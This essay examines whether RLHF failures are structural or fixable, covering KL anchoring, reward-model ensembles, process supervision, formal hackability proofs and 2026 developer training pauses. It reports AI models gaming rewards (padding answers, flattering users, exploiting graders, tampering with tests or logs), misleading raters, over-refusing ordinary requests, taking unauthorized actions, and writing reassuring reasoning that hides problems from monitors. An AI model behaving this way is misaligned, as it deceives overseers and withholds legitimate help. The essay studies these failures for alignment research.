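# Are RLHF failures structural or fixable? The evidence on KL anchoring, reward-model ensembles and process checks

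## How does RLHF work, and what would make its failures structural?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Most chatbot tasks don't come with a score, because nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply. But people can pick the better of two replies, and RLHF builds a score from many such choices. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard version to 2017 and describes it as the main way developers were adapting large language models before release.

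The score is an imperfect measure of what people approve of, and a model trained hard to raise it will also raise it in ways nobody wanted. Developers have several ways of limiting this, but people have long disagreed about whether those are enough or whether the problem lies in the method itself. Part of the confusion comes from the word "structural", which people use for at least three different claims.

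### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a model that came before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text, and fine-tuned it on example answers from about 40 contractors. RLHF itself then took three stages.

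The first stage is collecting comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the data contained a good deal of disagreement before any modelling began.

Next comes the reward model, which gives each response a score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model by swapping its last layer for one that outputs a single number. Fitting that number to the comparisons requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

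$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. If A scores 4 instead, the gap is 3 and the chance rises to 95%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert points out in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the gap counts, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A score of 2 therefore means nothing on its own, and the comparisons don't set an absolute standard for "good enough".

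The last stage trains the language model itself, which is called the policy when viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 31,000 further prompts and no human labels. Developers can gather fresh human comparisons of the new policy's responses between rounds of training, but within a round the reward model's scores are the only measure of response quality.

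The quantity that training maximises is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt drawn from a collection $D$, $y$ is a response drawn from the policy $\pi$, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the model before reinforcement learning. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the natural logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and its unit is the nat. The developer chooses beta ($\beta$), the penalty for each nat.

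Suppose the reference policy gives a response a probability of 0.2% and the new policy gives it 20%. The ratio is 100, and its logarithm is about 4.6 nats. With beta at 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.46 from that response's reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of that size corresponds to a preference of about 61% for the higher-scoring response. A response the starting model would rarely write therefore has to score well above familiar ones to offset the penalty. The objective has an exact solution, in which a smaller beta shifts the policy more strongly toward high-scoring responses.

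RLHF worked well enough to change the industry. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters.

### How the score and the goal come apart

Raters comparing answers to cooking questions might usually pick the longer one, because detail often helps. A reward model fitted to their choices would then score longer answers higher, and padding an answer is easier than improving its advice. After training, the language model would add four paragraphs of preamble to each recipe and score higher, even though the recipes were no better. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The score that training optimises is called the proxy reward, and the true quality it should track is called the gold reward.

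The bias toward length in the made-up cooking example also appears in real reward models. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested the reward model on summaries that people had improved with small edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, human raters preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Length explained a modest part of the gains in that study. With length held constant, raters' preference for the model's summaries over the human-written ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found a much larger effect in three other settings, where longer responses accounted for most of the rise in reward and training on length alone reproduced most of the improvement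 from RLHF. The task probably explains some of the difference, because Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, which left little room for padding.

A model can pad its answers and still improve overall. Overoptimisation is the later stage of training, when the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls. Stiennon and colleagues produced it by training policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. Light optimisation improved raters' opinion of the summaries. With further optimisation, their approval fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model earns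 more reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what training was meant to improve.

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, argue that an accurate reward model can fail in this way because its accuracy is an average over the responses that raters happened to compare. Training searches for whatever scores highest, so it favours responses whose scores are too high. If a reward model is nearly right about 999 kinds of response and badly overrates one, its average error will be low, but the policy will drift toward the overrated kind. The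 drift also carries the policy into kinds of text that were rare or absent in the comparisons, where nobody has checked the scores.

### Three safeguards and the errors they target

KL anchoring means subtracting beta times the KL divergence in the objective above. It targets the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text by keeping the policy's responses similar to those that raters compared.

A reward-model ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results, for example by taking the mean or the minimum. This is meant to reduce errors specific to one model, since a response that one model overrates may not be overrated by the rest. Errors that all the models share will remain, such as a bias toward longer responses learned from the same raters.

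Process supervision rewards the individual steps of a solution, usually through a process reward model that scores each one, whereas outcome supervision rewards only the final result. Process supervision is meant to avoid rewarding a right answer that the model reached by a lucky guess or faulty reasoning.

### Three meanings of "structural"

The mildest claim, which we can call the residue claim, is that some reward hacking always remains. Lambert holds this view, calling over-optimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model, but he also lists ways to mitigate it. These positions are consistent because a problem that can't be eliminated can still be reduced to a tolerable level, as banks do with card fraud.

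A stronger claim is that no repair within RLHF removes the fault. Casper and colleagues come close to it by calling a problem "fundamental" if only a method other than RLHF could fully overcome it, though they allow that better practice can ease many such problems. In that sense, the claim is hard to distinguish from the residue claim. To be a meaningfully different claim, it must mean that repairs leave the harm about as large as before, because training pressure shifts from the error someone has fixed to one that nobody has.

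*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which fixing one fault caused another. They trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against a reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token to shorten its responses. The responses got shorter, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test held steady. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy moved from its starting level, so the penalty caused the overconfidence and the drop in accuracy.

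The case is good evidence that a repair can move a fault, but weaker evidence that every repair must. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that additive penalties, such as a flat penalty per token, degraded performance at every strength they tried, because a model can earn the bonus for brevity even when its answer is bad. They instead multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as a response grows longer than others to the same prompt, so a bad short answer gains little. In RLHF training with this method, responses grew moderately at first and then shortened. The model kept the reward gains of ordinary training while using far fewer tokens, and its performance stayed comparable. This appears to fix the length fault, but the bias may have moved to another trait. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test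 responses can distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved, even if the true quality of every response is known. They also prove that examining the trained policy's own responses, and tracking several traits at once, can distinguish the two. The no-repair claim can therefore be tested one repair at a time, although none of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed had reported the evidence that would settle it.

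The remaining claim is that hacking gets worse as models or optimisation become stronger. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, calling reward hacking a "structural instability of proxy-based alignment under scale". They argue that a reward compresses many human aims into one number, so quite different behaviours receive the same score, and a more capable policy is better at finding the easiest ones. Stronger optimisation and stronger models need separate evidence. The summarisation experiment shows the effect of optimising harder against one fixed reward model. It doesn't show whether next year's model, with next year's reward model, will hack more. Casper and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which more capable agents hacked more often, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, does not infer any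 general effect of scale from comparing hacking rates across models. Such rates depend on details like whether a model could read the scoring code and what the testers counted as an exploit.

A failure is mitigable if better practice can keep it below a level that matters, even if it never reaches zero. Suppose a developer can tolerate serious reward hacking in 0.5% of responses, and the present rate is 2%. Mitigation would then mean cutting the rate to 0.5% or less.

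- If the rate falls to 0.3% and stays there, the residue claim is true and the failure is mitigable. The two are compatible.
- If every repair that cuts padding to 0.3% pushes some other fault up to 2%, the total never gets under the limit. The no-repair claim is then true and the failure is not mitigable by RLHF.
- If the rate is 0.3% today but climbs past 0.5% with each stronger model, faster than developers can improve their safeguards, the growth claim is true and mitigation was temporary.

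Someone who thinks RLHF failures can be mitigated can therefore accept that reward hacking never disappears. They must deny both that it always reappears elsewhere and that it outpaces the safeguards. The tolerable rate of hacking also depends on the use. A rate of padded answers that annoys people looking for recipes would be alarming if it were the rate of faked test results in software.

### Human feedback and verifiable rewards

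Much of the recent evidence on reward hacking comes from a related method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which uses no human preferences. An automatic check supplies the score, often just 1 or 0, by testing whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one or whether a program passes its tests. According to Liu and colleagues, the difficulty with human feedback is estimating what people want from noisy and conflicting choices, while automatic checks are much less noisy but success may be so rare that the model has little to learn from.

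A check can be exact but narrow. It doesn't measure whether a correct answer is clear, safe or honestly reasoned, and a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. Wang and colleagues therefore treat both methods as versions of one flaw, optimising a simplified measure. *EvalSafetyGap* provides some support for this view. It reports a comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, a sibling model that DeepSeek trained further with reinforcement learning on automatically checked rewards. On a tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The survey calls this result suggestive, and it covers only one model family under one protocol. Still, it is evidence against the idea that reward hacking comes only from unreliable human raters.

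The cause of a given fault, and its cure, carry over less easily. *EvalSafetyGap* lists several distinct things called reward hacking, including exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests and tampering with the environment in which the tests run. Even the same symptom can have different causes. In RLHF, according to Li and colleagues, responses grow longer because the reward model is biased toward long ones. Under verifiable rewards, they grow because a longer chain of reasoning slightly raises the chance of a correct answer. Training a reward model to ignore length helps only in the first case, because the second has no learned reward model to correct. Likewise, a programmer who finds a hole in a test suite can rewrite the test, but a reward model's bias toward a confident tone is not located in any particular line of code. The rate of cheating on coding tasks therefore shows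 what strong optimisation does to an imperfect check, but it is a poor guide to how often a model trained on human preferences will flatter its users, or to whether an ensemble would prevent this.

The separation is even harder to make in released models, because developers now use both methods on the same model. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024 that used about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1 went through large-scale training on verifiable rewards, then a final stage that combined them with preference-based reward models. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and merge their skills into one model. When a model trained in these ways cheats, its behaviour alone does not show which reward taught it to.

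## What do developers and critics actually claim?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their reinforcement learning. In their explanations, they described reward hacking as a problem they were still working on, and they mostly credited remedies other than KL anchoring, reward-model ensembles and process supervision. They would have had little reason to pause training over reward hacking if they had believed these three methods kept it within acceptable limits.

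### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

In autumn 2026, Anthropic reviewed a set of cybersecurity incidents involving its Claude models and admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It found no single root cause. It also found that what it called biased reasoning had declined across its production models, and guessed that this was due to updated training environments, the tasks and graders that a model practises on. Anthropic described reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning as work that becomes harder. This is weaker than the growth claim, because harder work can still succeed, but it doesn't show that existing safeguards are enough.

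OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes an earlier two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to deploy, while staff secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had supplied more evidence of alignment. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and some were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools at the start of September. Worries about hacking skills and unauthorised actions prompted these decisions, so they don't reflect concern about reward hacking alone, but they do suggest that neither company thought its usual safeguards were enough for its newest models.

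OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new evaluations and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. Like process supervision, this monitoring looks at steps, but it catches bad behaviour after training, whereas process supervision changes what training rewards. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) reports gains at OpenAI from rewarding traits such as honesty directly, and calls this an early proof of concept. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) has separate sections on evaluating training environments, monitoring training data and the risk of "Goodharting".

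In these statements, the two companies describe a cycle of finding failures, repairing environments and watching more closely, but they don't call the three measures adequate. Google DeepMind and Meta may take another view, and statements from two companies aren't enough to show what the whole industry believes.

### What training recipes imply

Developers' training choices are a separate kind of evidence. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls the KL penalty the main lever that practitioners use against overoptimisation. In *Lecture 10*, however, he describes developers dropping it when they train agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The team behind GLM-5, a Chinese model, removed the penalty to speed up improvement. Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Lambert and his colleagues tested a small penalty in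 TMax, their recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient to zero.

Lambert's explanation is that agent training has a more urgent kind of drift to control. One copy of the model generates long sequences of actions while another learns from them, and the two can diverge. Developers now limit the gap between those copies instead of the distance from the starting model. He also considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models, which makes anchoring to the starting model less necessary.

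But in Lecture 9 he also describes models exploiting graders and test harnesses in large-scale training on verifiable and agentic tasks. The two observations are consistent if overoptimisation means exploiting errors in a learned reward, because replacing the reward model with an automatic check removes those errors but leaves any flaws in the check. Dropping the KL penalty therefore shows that these developers found it unnecessary for agents, or found its drawbacks too great. It doesn't show that they considered reward hacking solved, and it is weak evidence of how OpenAI or Anthropic train on human preferences.

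Process supervision is harder to recommend for the chain of thought, the working text that many models write before an answer. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function during training. The same technical error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Calling it an error implies that Anthropic meant to leave the reasoning unscored. The usual worry is that a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good will learn to write reassuring reasoning, and anyone monitoring it will miss the problems they most need to see. Scoring the steps of a mathematical proof for correctness needn't carry the same risk, but process supervision can't be a blanket recommendation if a leading developer tries to avoid rewarding some reasoning steps.

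### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues produced the most detailed list of charges against RLHF in 2023. They sorted 23 problems into 13 that better practice within RLHF could address and 10 that would require some other method to overcome fully. (The body of the paper has a misprint at the crucial point, where it says that RLHF "could" fully address the fundamental problems. The discussion section correctly has "cannot".)

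| Stage | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative raters and getting good feedback from them; raters' harmful biases; raters who poison the data; careless mistakes (marginal); raters who can't see all the relevant information; biased data collection | People judge difficult tasks badly; models can mislead raters; better data costs more; richer kinds of feedback take more effort |
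| Reward model | Evaluating a reward model is difficult and expensive | One person's values don't fit neatly into a reward function (marginal); one function can't represent a diverse society ("trivial"); a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels (marginal); optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking |
| Policy | Reinforcement learning is hard to do well; attackers can exploit the policy (marginal); the starting model's biases carry over; responses lose variety | A policy can fail in use even if its training rewards were correct (marginal); optimal agents tend to seek power |
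| Training both together | The policy changes the data that later feedback is based on; frequent new feedback is costly, but infrequent feedback lets the policy overfit | None |

Casper and colleagues distinguish tractable problems with human feedback from fundamental ones. In one experiment, people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards it. Casper and colleagues call this tractable because developers could show raters the missing information. In another experiment, people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. Casper and colleagues consider this problem fundamental because more information doesn't help a rater who can't judge it, and they expect the difficulty to grow as models surpass human experts.

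Comparisons record which response raters preferred but not by how much, so training can favour the worse response. Suppose response A is worth 1 and response B is worth 10, but raters recognise B's value only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. They will choose A in 60% of comparisons, so training favours A, even though B's average is 4 on the raters' own valuations. Numerical ratings would capture the size of the difference, but raters use numbers inconsistently. For Llama 2, as Lambert describes, Meta had raters mark how strongly they preferred a response and trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between scores where the preference was stronger. This eases a problem listed as fundamental but does not remove it.

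The labels in brackets come from an appendix in which Casper and colleagues explain each decision, and their explanations weaken the division considerably. They call five classifications marginal. They class careless mistakes as tractable, although nobody can eliminate them, and bad generalisation by the reward model as fundamental, although they write that it "can and should be addressed by improved sampling". Effort can reduce both problems but not eliminate them, so it isn't clear why they belong in different categories. Casper and colleagues also call the point about a diverse society trivial, because any method of alignment faces it.

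Without the marginal and trivial cases, six fundamental problems remain. Two are budget trade-offs, which any method that collects data from people will face. The other four are more serious: people can't judge some tasks, models can mislead the people judging them, an imperfect reward can lead to hacking, and capable agents have reasons to seek power. But the appendix's stated ground for the reward hacking problem is only that, with an imperfect reward model, hacking "will always be a possibility", which is no more than the residue claim.

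The columns also classify causes rather than symptoms, so one symptom can appear in both. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, appears under raters' biases (tractable), raters being misled (fundamental) and power-seeking (fundamental). A developer who chose raters more carefully might reduce the first source of sycophancy without affecting the other two.

Casper and colleagues suggest tracking KL divergence and disagreement within an ensemble to detect overoptimisation, and they include process supervision among the ways to improve feedback on tasks with many steps. They advise combining several safety measures whose failures are uncorrelated, so that one catches what another misses, but add that such measures may be hard to find because many of RLHF's problems affect other methods too. KL anchoring also inherits the faults of the model it anchors to, and they describe a model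 trained on web text as a convenient starting point rather than a principled one.

### The stronger structural arguments

Critics in 2026 went further, arguing that the source of the trouble is the act of turning human aims into a fixed target. Wang and colleagues call their version the proxy compression hypothesis. Let $z$ stand for everything that matters about a response, including its truthfulness, tone and safety. The true objective $r^*$ and the evaluator $e$ both depend on it:

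$$r^*(x,y)=f(z;x,y), \qquad e(x,y)=C(z;x,y)$$

The function $C$ compresses, meaning it gives many different responses the same score. For example, if an evaluator adds marks for correctness and polish, an answer with 9 for correctness and 5 for polish scores 14, and so does one with 5 for correctness and 9 for polish. If polish is easier to produce, training will tend to produce the second answer. Outcome supervision also compresses, because it scores only the final answer and discards the steps.

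According to the hypothesis, three forces combine to produce reward hacking. Compression creates blind spots, optimisation pushes the policy into them, and when developers update the evaluator alongside the policy, the two can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Wang and colleagues expect the exploitation to escalate as policies become more capable, from padding and flattery to fabricated reasoning, then to manipulating the judge, and finally to tampering with tests or logs.

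This account explains what each safeguard does. KL anchoring restrains the optimisation, process supervision reduces the compression by keeping information about the steps, and an ensemble helps if its members have lost different information. But the account doesn't show that these safeguards can't work well enough. Every exam and medical test discards information, and many are still good enough for their purpose. Whether compression does serious harm depends on what the score leaves out and how easily a policy can exploit the omission. Wang and colleagues call hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising under such bottlenecks, but inevitability doesn't establish how often it happens, so the hypothesis needs measurements before it can support more than the residue claim.

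Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the case on philosophical grounds. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, a point that goes back to David Hume. A rater might pick A over B out of conviction, on a whim or through a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice is the same each time. Isaiah Berlin argued that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common scale, so a single score must weigh them arbitrarily. A capable AI system also changes the world that its values were written for. For example, developers might train a model to be transparent, which they define as explaining itself clearly. If the model later becomes able to write clear explanations that don't match how it reached its answers, that definition can't distinguish them from accurate ones.

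Each difficulty has partial remedies, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. More preference data might reveal what people value, but if their values conflict, the data will contain the conflict. Developers can track several objectives separately, but something must still weigh them against each other when the model acts, and by then their meanings may have changed. Spizzirri argues that developers are trapped once they freeze the reward model and optimise against it, and that regular retraining doesn't free them because each round only replaces one frozen target with a newer one. Spizzirri wants systems whose values keep developing through interaction, and leaves open whether anyone can build them.

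The argument is strongest where values really conflict. It explains less about padded recipes, which are worse by the raters' own standards. It also depends on a form of the growth claim, that powerful systems will exploit an outdated target faster than developers can update it. Philosophy can't settle that claim, which needs evidence from training. Spizzirri also concedes, much as a defender of mitigation would argue, that RLHF is often adequate for bounded tools under outside monitoring, where frequent retraining can keep the gap tolerable.

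In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) likewise calls RLHF-style correction "practically indispensable at the current stage". Chai compares it to keeping order in a city with police but no property rights, and proposes building models from competing modules so that bad behaviour costs the module responsible. Yet Chai promises only to make misalignment costly, detectable and correctable. If that standard is acceptable for the replacement, it is hard to reject RLHF just because some misalignment remains.

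### What practitioners reply

Lambert's reply is partly historical. In 2023, people blamed "too much RLHF" when Meta's Llama 2 Chat refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Lambert thinks such refusals reflected an overcautious period of development more than the algorithm's potential. Safety was one of the things developers could steer with RLHF, and they steered too far. His course notes, in RLHF Book's *Lecture 9 plan — Over-Optimization and Regularization*, attribute the problem to deployment settings and the goals of data curation, and propose better data as the fix.

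This is a good answer to anyone who thinks RLHF must produce timid models, but a weaker one to the critics above, because the training data may have encouraged over-refusal. Correcting a badly chosen target doesn't show that developers can stop a policy from exploiting a well-chosen one. Lambert doesn't claim otherwise. He opens the same lecture with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, and warns that optimising a proxy hard enough "always breaks it". He is optimistic about how much useful training developers can do before that point.

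Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper behind the standard method, defended RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that it is hard to work productively on more challenging alignment problems "without first implementing basic solutions". He acknowledged "fundamental difficulties", including that people struggle to evaluate the consequences of a model's actions and that a model might behave well until it is too late to correct. He had worked on RLHF partly to encourage research on fixes, such as having AI systems help people judge difficult work.

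Critics at the time objected that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid whatever looks bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models trained without it, or deliberately give a model weak overseers and have stronger ones check the results. He disagreed more sharply with those who said the approach couldn't work. He thought almost all of their arguments applied only to models above human level, and it wasn't clear how far above. That is less reassuring as models approach human level. He considered it an open empirical question whether models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures, and thought the existing arguments might justify 50% confidence that they would, but not 90%.

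Spizzirri argues that even if AI systems help people judge each successive model, as Christiano proposes, each round still gives the next a fixed target, though a smaller and better-checked one. Christiano could accept this and still think the errors are small enough to manage. They disagree about whether the errors will stay small as models improve.

AI companies, as well as outside critics, have documented RLHF's failings. Researchers at OpenAI made overoptimisation measurable by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training policies against smaller ones. Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, so that they could optimise against one and check the result with the other. OpenAI also found that people missed most of the critical errors in summaries. Casper and colleagues took much of their evidence on sycophancy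 from Anthropic, and they thanked Nathan Lambert, among others, for comments on their list of RLHF's failings.

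## Is some reward hacking unavoidable in principle?

Some reward hacking is unavoidable in principle under fairly weak assumptions. Several proofs show that a reward that differs from the true goal can favour worse behaviour, or will draw effort away from whatever it leaves out. These proofs strongly support this conclusion, but they provide much less evidence about how large the harm is or whether it grows with capability.

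### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare whole policies instead of single responses. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, satisfies

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

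where $J$ is the average total reward that a policy earns. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner values those two rooms more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but is still unhackable, because switching to a higher-scoring set of rooms never reduces the number cleaned.

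That second proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, averages 1.5 clean rooms but earns a proxy reward of only 0.5. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, averages just 0.6 clean rooms but earns a higher proxy reward of 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can vary their action probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same value and is therefore useless. The only other exception is when the true reward is constant. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions but nothing else about the environment.

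The idea is easiest to see for policies that can pick a plan at the start and stick to it. Suppose the proxy never contradicts the true reward. Then one policy is best on both measures and another is worst on both. Following the best with some probability and the worst otherwise gives every value in between. Now suppose a third policy matches the 60% mix on the true reward but the 40% mix on the proxy. The 50% mix is then worse than this policy on the true reward and better on the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. So any third policy must match the same mix on both measures, and policies must rank in the same order under both rewards. The proof is harder for policies that choose afresh at each step, but the conclusion is the same.

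The theorem covers any set of policies with room to vary a little in every direction, including the set of all policies that nearly maximise the proxy. The set of policies within a small KL divergence of a reference policy also has that room, so the critics are right, on this definition, that KL anchoring can't make a proxy unhackable. They are also right about ensembles and process reward models, since each still produces a reward that differs from the true one.

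But Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable even if the only policies it ranks in the wrong order have true values of 9.99 and 10, or if training would never find them. The paper also says that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". It cites Pan and colleagues, who tested hand-built flawed proxies in nine settings and found that optimisation led to hacking in five. It also observes that, as of 2022, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking.

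There are also mathematical exceptions. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that some useful unhackable proxy always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition that excludes only a degenerate case.) Their proof gradually alters the true reward until two policies tie, and stops just before they swap places. This isn't a practical method, because a developer would need to know the true reward to use it. A language model is also a borderline case for the main theorem, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts to respond to. The policies it can represent therefore can't vary in every direction, and infinite policy sets with this limit sometimes allow an unhackable proxy and sometimes don't.

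### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

A hackable proxy might do no harm if training never reached the policies it misranks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which enough optimisation is certain to do harm. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot maximises a proxy reward that includes only $J < L$ of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise indefinitely.

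Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The resource limit is that the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose the reward counts only revenue and engagement, and the system starts with little of either:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy reward | True value |
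|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first because revenue and engagement are scarce. Later it reduces other things that the designers value more than the added revenue and engagement, and the final state is worse than the start.

A robot that fully optimises a proxy reward drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy reward includes. That would raise the proxy reward, so the robot would not have finished optimising. Whether this end point is bad depends on further conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the true value ends up below any given level if, roughly, raising any attribute further eventually takes more resources than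 the gain is worth, and at least one omitted attribute has a minimum low enough for that level.

The severity of the harm therefore depends on how bad we assume things can get. In the table, where the minimum is zero, the final loss is about 12% of the starting value. A chatbot that pads its answers can waste only a limited amount of a reader's time, but an agent that controls a company's servers could do far more damage before reaching any minimum.

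Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two methods can avoid this problem. In the first, the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, so improving a suitably chosen proxy also improves the true value. However, it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, the person keeps updating the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at that moment. Each round then improves the true value, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the updates. Combining the two methods leads to the best achievable state.

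This partly answers Spizzirri, who argued that retraining only replaces one frozen target with another. In this model, a series of frozen targets is good enough, but only if the person can see the current state and knows which attributes now matter most. Raters who miss more than half of the critical errors in a summary don't meet that condition.

### Paying only for what can be measured

Economists had studied a similar problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) sought to explain why so many contracts pay a fixed wage instead of rewarding performance. One of its examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some might cheat, like the South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her classes answers to a state test to improve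 her own rating.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention between tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. The employer offers a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, though the worker is willing to do some work without the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the model to a homeowner who can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their courtesy or attention to detail. They assume the job is worth nothing to the homeowner without some of the unmeasured work.

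The best contract then has no bonus. Even a small bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on punctuality pay better than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor spends no time on detail and the job is worthless. With a fixed wage, the contractor has no financial reason to prefer either task and is willing to divide the time as the owner asks.

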